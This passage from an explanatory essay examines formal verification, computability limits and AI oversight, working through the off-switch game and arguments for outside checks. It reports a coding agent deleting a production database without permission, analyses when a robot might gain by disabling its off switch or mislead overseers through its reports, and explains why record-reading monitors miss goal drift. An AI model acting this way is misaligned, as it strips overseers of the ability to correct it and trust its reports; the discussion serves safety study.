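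According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as described. If a cosmic ray changed the memory, the proof's predictions would no longer apply. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the developers' model, which leaves out timing, so an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes. The developers have removed some assumptions over the years. *seL4*, an article in Communications of the ACM, assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors the developers now verify its output too. Some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, however, and they need other kinds of evidence.

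The specification may also fail to describe what people want. The developers of the seL4 kernel test verified code partly to check for this. The problem is manageable for a kernel because its specification concerns memory and messages. Nobody has an equally exact specification of "does not harm people", and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their filter. An AI could be proved to satisfy a bad specification and still reliably do the wrong thing.

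The kernel can still help contain an AI that nobody has verified. If developers configure it correctly, it prevents a program from accessing memory without permission, whatever the program computes, so nobody has to predict the AI's behaviour. This guarantee does not extend to people who read the AI's output and act on it.

The theorems rule out a universal checker for AI safety, but proofs for particular designs remain possible, so the theorems don't imply that nobody can verify an AI's safety. How much such a proof is worth depends on how well its specification and assumptions fit the world.

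### Whether the theorems cap what AI can do

The theorems set a permanent limit on AI. No future system, however intelligent, will correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt, or predict the behavior of another system that runs a copy of its prediction program and does the opposite of what the copy predicts.

No one has derived from these limits a practical ceiling on what AI can achieve in science, engineering or mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Neither Gödel's nor Turing's theorem gave any reason to expect the lower score rather than the higher one. The higher score also does not show that AI has overcome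 the theorems, because mathematicians had already found the answers to these problems by ordinary means.

Chess shows that a machine can be highly capable despite a real computational limit. Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of positions at about 10⁴⁴, far too many for any computer to examine one by one. Perfect play from the opening may therefore remain out of reach, yet programs have long beaten the best human players. To surpass people at a task, a machine only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than they do. If mechanism is true, the limits on computation also apply to people, so those limits don't guarantee that people will remain better than machines at any task.

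### Fallible but dangerous

Even a superintelligence would have questions it could not answer, which some people find reassuring, but failing on one question does not disable a machine. Someone who knows how to construct the program D for an AI system can make the system give a wrong answer about D, or no answer, but this gives her no control over anything else the system does.

The harm a system can do depends on its error rate, what it can affect and how many decisions it makes. Suppose one program gets 5% of its film recommendations wrong and another sends one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. The second is far more reliable, but if it makes a million payments a day, it misdirects about ten of them. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database without permission, at a time when nobody was supposed to change the code. *The Ineliminable Anchor*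 (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as an example of what can happen without timely checks.

A system can also do harm without making any mistakes. For example, a criminal could use a program that correctly identifies a weakness in a hospital's network, and the program becomes more useful to him as its error rate falls.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a fallible AI would have a reason to let people correct it. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what an action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The model sets the value of being off at 0.

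Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If it defers to a person who misjudges the action with probability e, the average is

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

A person who never errs raises the average from 4 to 7, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. Deferring is better than acting when e is below 0.3.

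If the action is good with probability p instead of 0.7, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, the robot therefore gains by deferring if e is below 1 − p, meaning that the person misjudges the action less often than the robot would be wrong to go ahead. The table shows how this changes as the robot becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if she errs less than |
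|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by letting a person decide whether to switch it off if that person always judges correctly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether its planned action is good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, deferring is optimal only if the person never errs. Fallibility alone therefore does not make a robot accept correction, because it could be wrong about an action but certain of its worth, and would then treat the person's attempt to stop it as her mistake. The robot has a reason to defer if it is uncertain about the action and has evidence that her decision tracks what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action from her decision.

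Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the machine is the better judge

The table also shows the main objection to relying on deference, which is that as the robot becomes a better judge, the person has to be better too, or deferring does more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A machine that understood the world much better than adults do might judge them equally unfit to switch it off.

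This comparison assumes, however, that the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose it puts the probability that an action is good at 0.99, when such actions are good only 70% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot acts, expecting a payoff of 9.8, but gets 4 on average. Deferring would have given an average of 6. The more confident the robot is, the less reason it sees to let anyone check it. People can reduce this problem by comparing the robot's past estimates with what happened. After enough well-measured successes on similar tasks, the case for checking every routine action becomes weak.

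Some harm is irreversible, and then the stakes are no longer equal on both sides. Suppose a good action is worth 10 but a bad one costs 1,000, and the robot is right 99% of the time. Acting is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 on average. If a person errs 5% of the time, deferring to her is worth

0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 8.9.

She errs five times as often as the robot, yet deferring is much better, because a mistaken veto loses only 10 and a mistaken approval is rare. But if she judges the action no better than a coin toss would, deferring has a slightly negative expected value, and the robot should switch itself off. The argument also reverses when delay itself would cause the irreversible harm, so a car about to hit someone should brake without asking.

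Running many copies of one system adds to the danger because they may all make the same mistake at once. AI checkers often share the errors of the systems they check, but a person whose errors differ can spot the mistake in one copy and stop the others. She loses much of this advantage if she relies on the system's own account of its actions. Suppose, in the original example, that the robot's reports mislead her into approving 90% of bad actions along with all the good ones. Deferring to her is then worth 7 − 2.7 = 4.3, only slightly more than the 4 for acting at once.

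The model covers a single decision, in which the robot can learn only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other ways to learn, it might gain by disabling its off switch, finding out more, and then deciding for itself. So there is a good case for machines accepting correction when they are uncertain, when people can judge the action reasonably well, or when mistakes would be irreversible. That case depends on the stakes and on measured error rates, which cannot be derived from Gödel's and Turing's theorems.

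### Human judgement as an outside anchor

Li and colleagues argue from the theorems that AI systems will always need something from outside themselves. They point to Turing's sequences of ever stronger systems, in which no machine can always recognise the genuine descriptions of later stages. Turing called the ability to recognise them "intuition". Li and colleagues compare this limit with one in AI oversight, where a monitor that applies rules to a system's own records sometimes cannot tell whether the system still pursues the goal people gave it. The missing information has to enter from outside, at a point they call an anchor.

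The central proof is simpler than this background suggests. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. For example, a coding agent is told to update a service that it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service whose responses look the same as the intended one's, the agent's records won't reveal the mistake.

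This argument does not depend on computability, since it would apply even to a monitor that could solve the halting problem. It applies equally to a person who has only the same record. A pharmacist who counts tablets by weight cannot tell from her own log that the scale is wrong. She needs a standard weight, or a colleague who counts by hand. The outside information need not come from a person. Li and colleagues give the example of a paper that cites a work that may not exist. Reading the paper cannot show whether the work exists, but a search of the literature can, and a program can do the search.

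Li and colleagues also prove that no program can determine, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof uses a system that simulates a program P and changes its goal if P halts. Anything that could always answer correctly would have to do more than a computer can, and they acknowledge that "its physical or human realization requires a separate argument". Lucas and Penrose tried to give such an argument but failed. If people are machines, they cannot recognise every genuine stage in Turing's sequences or foresee every change of goal either.

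A better reason for regular checks is that errors accumulate. If each step of a task is right with probability 0.95 whenever the earlier ones were right, the chance that the first L steps are all right is 0.95ᴸ. This stays above one half for at most 13 steps, so a designer who wants at least even odds of an error-free stretch should check every 13 steps. Without checks, a 100-step task would have only a 0.6% chance of containing no mistake. If checks every 13 steps each find and repair an existing error at least 99% of the time, and never spoil correct work, the chance that an error survives at least one check is at most 3.8%. The calculation is the same whether the checker is a person, a program or both, and fewer checks are needed as AI systems improve.

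Human checks often fall short of that standard. Li and colleagues report that roughly one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a nonexistent work. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Some people missed the AI's errors or replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. Having a person check an AI's work therefore doesn't guarantee that the result is correct, and developers have to measure how many errors the person corrects and how many she introduces.

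Li and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people in charge of the goals themselves. They consider only systems that serve human purposes, and hold that the people or institutions whose purposes these are should have the authority to set and change them. This authority does not depend on people being better judges than machines, just as a patient may refuse an operation even though her surgeon knows far more about it.
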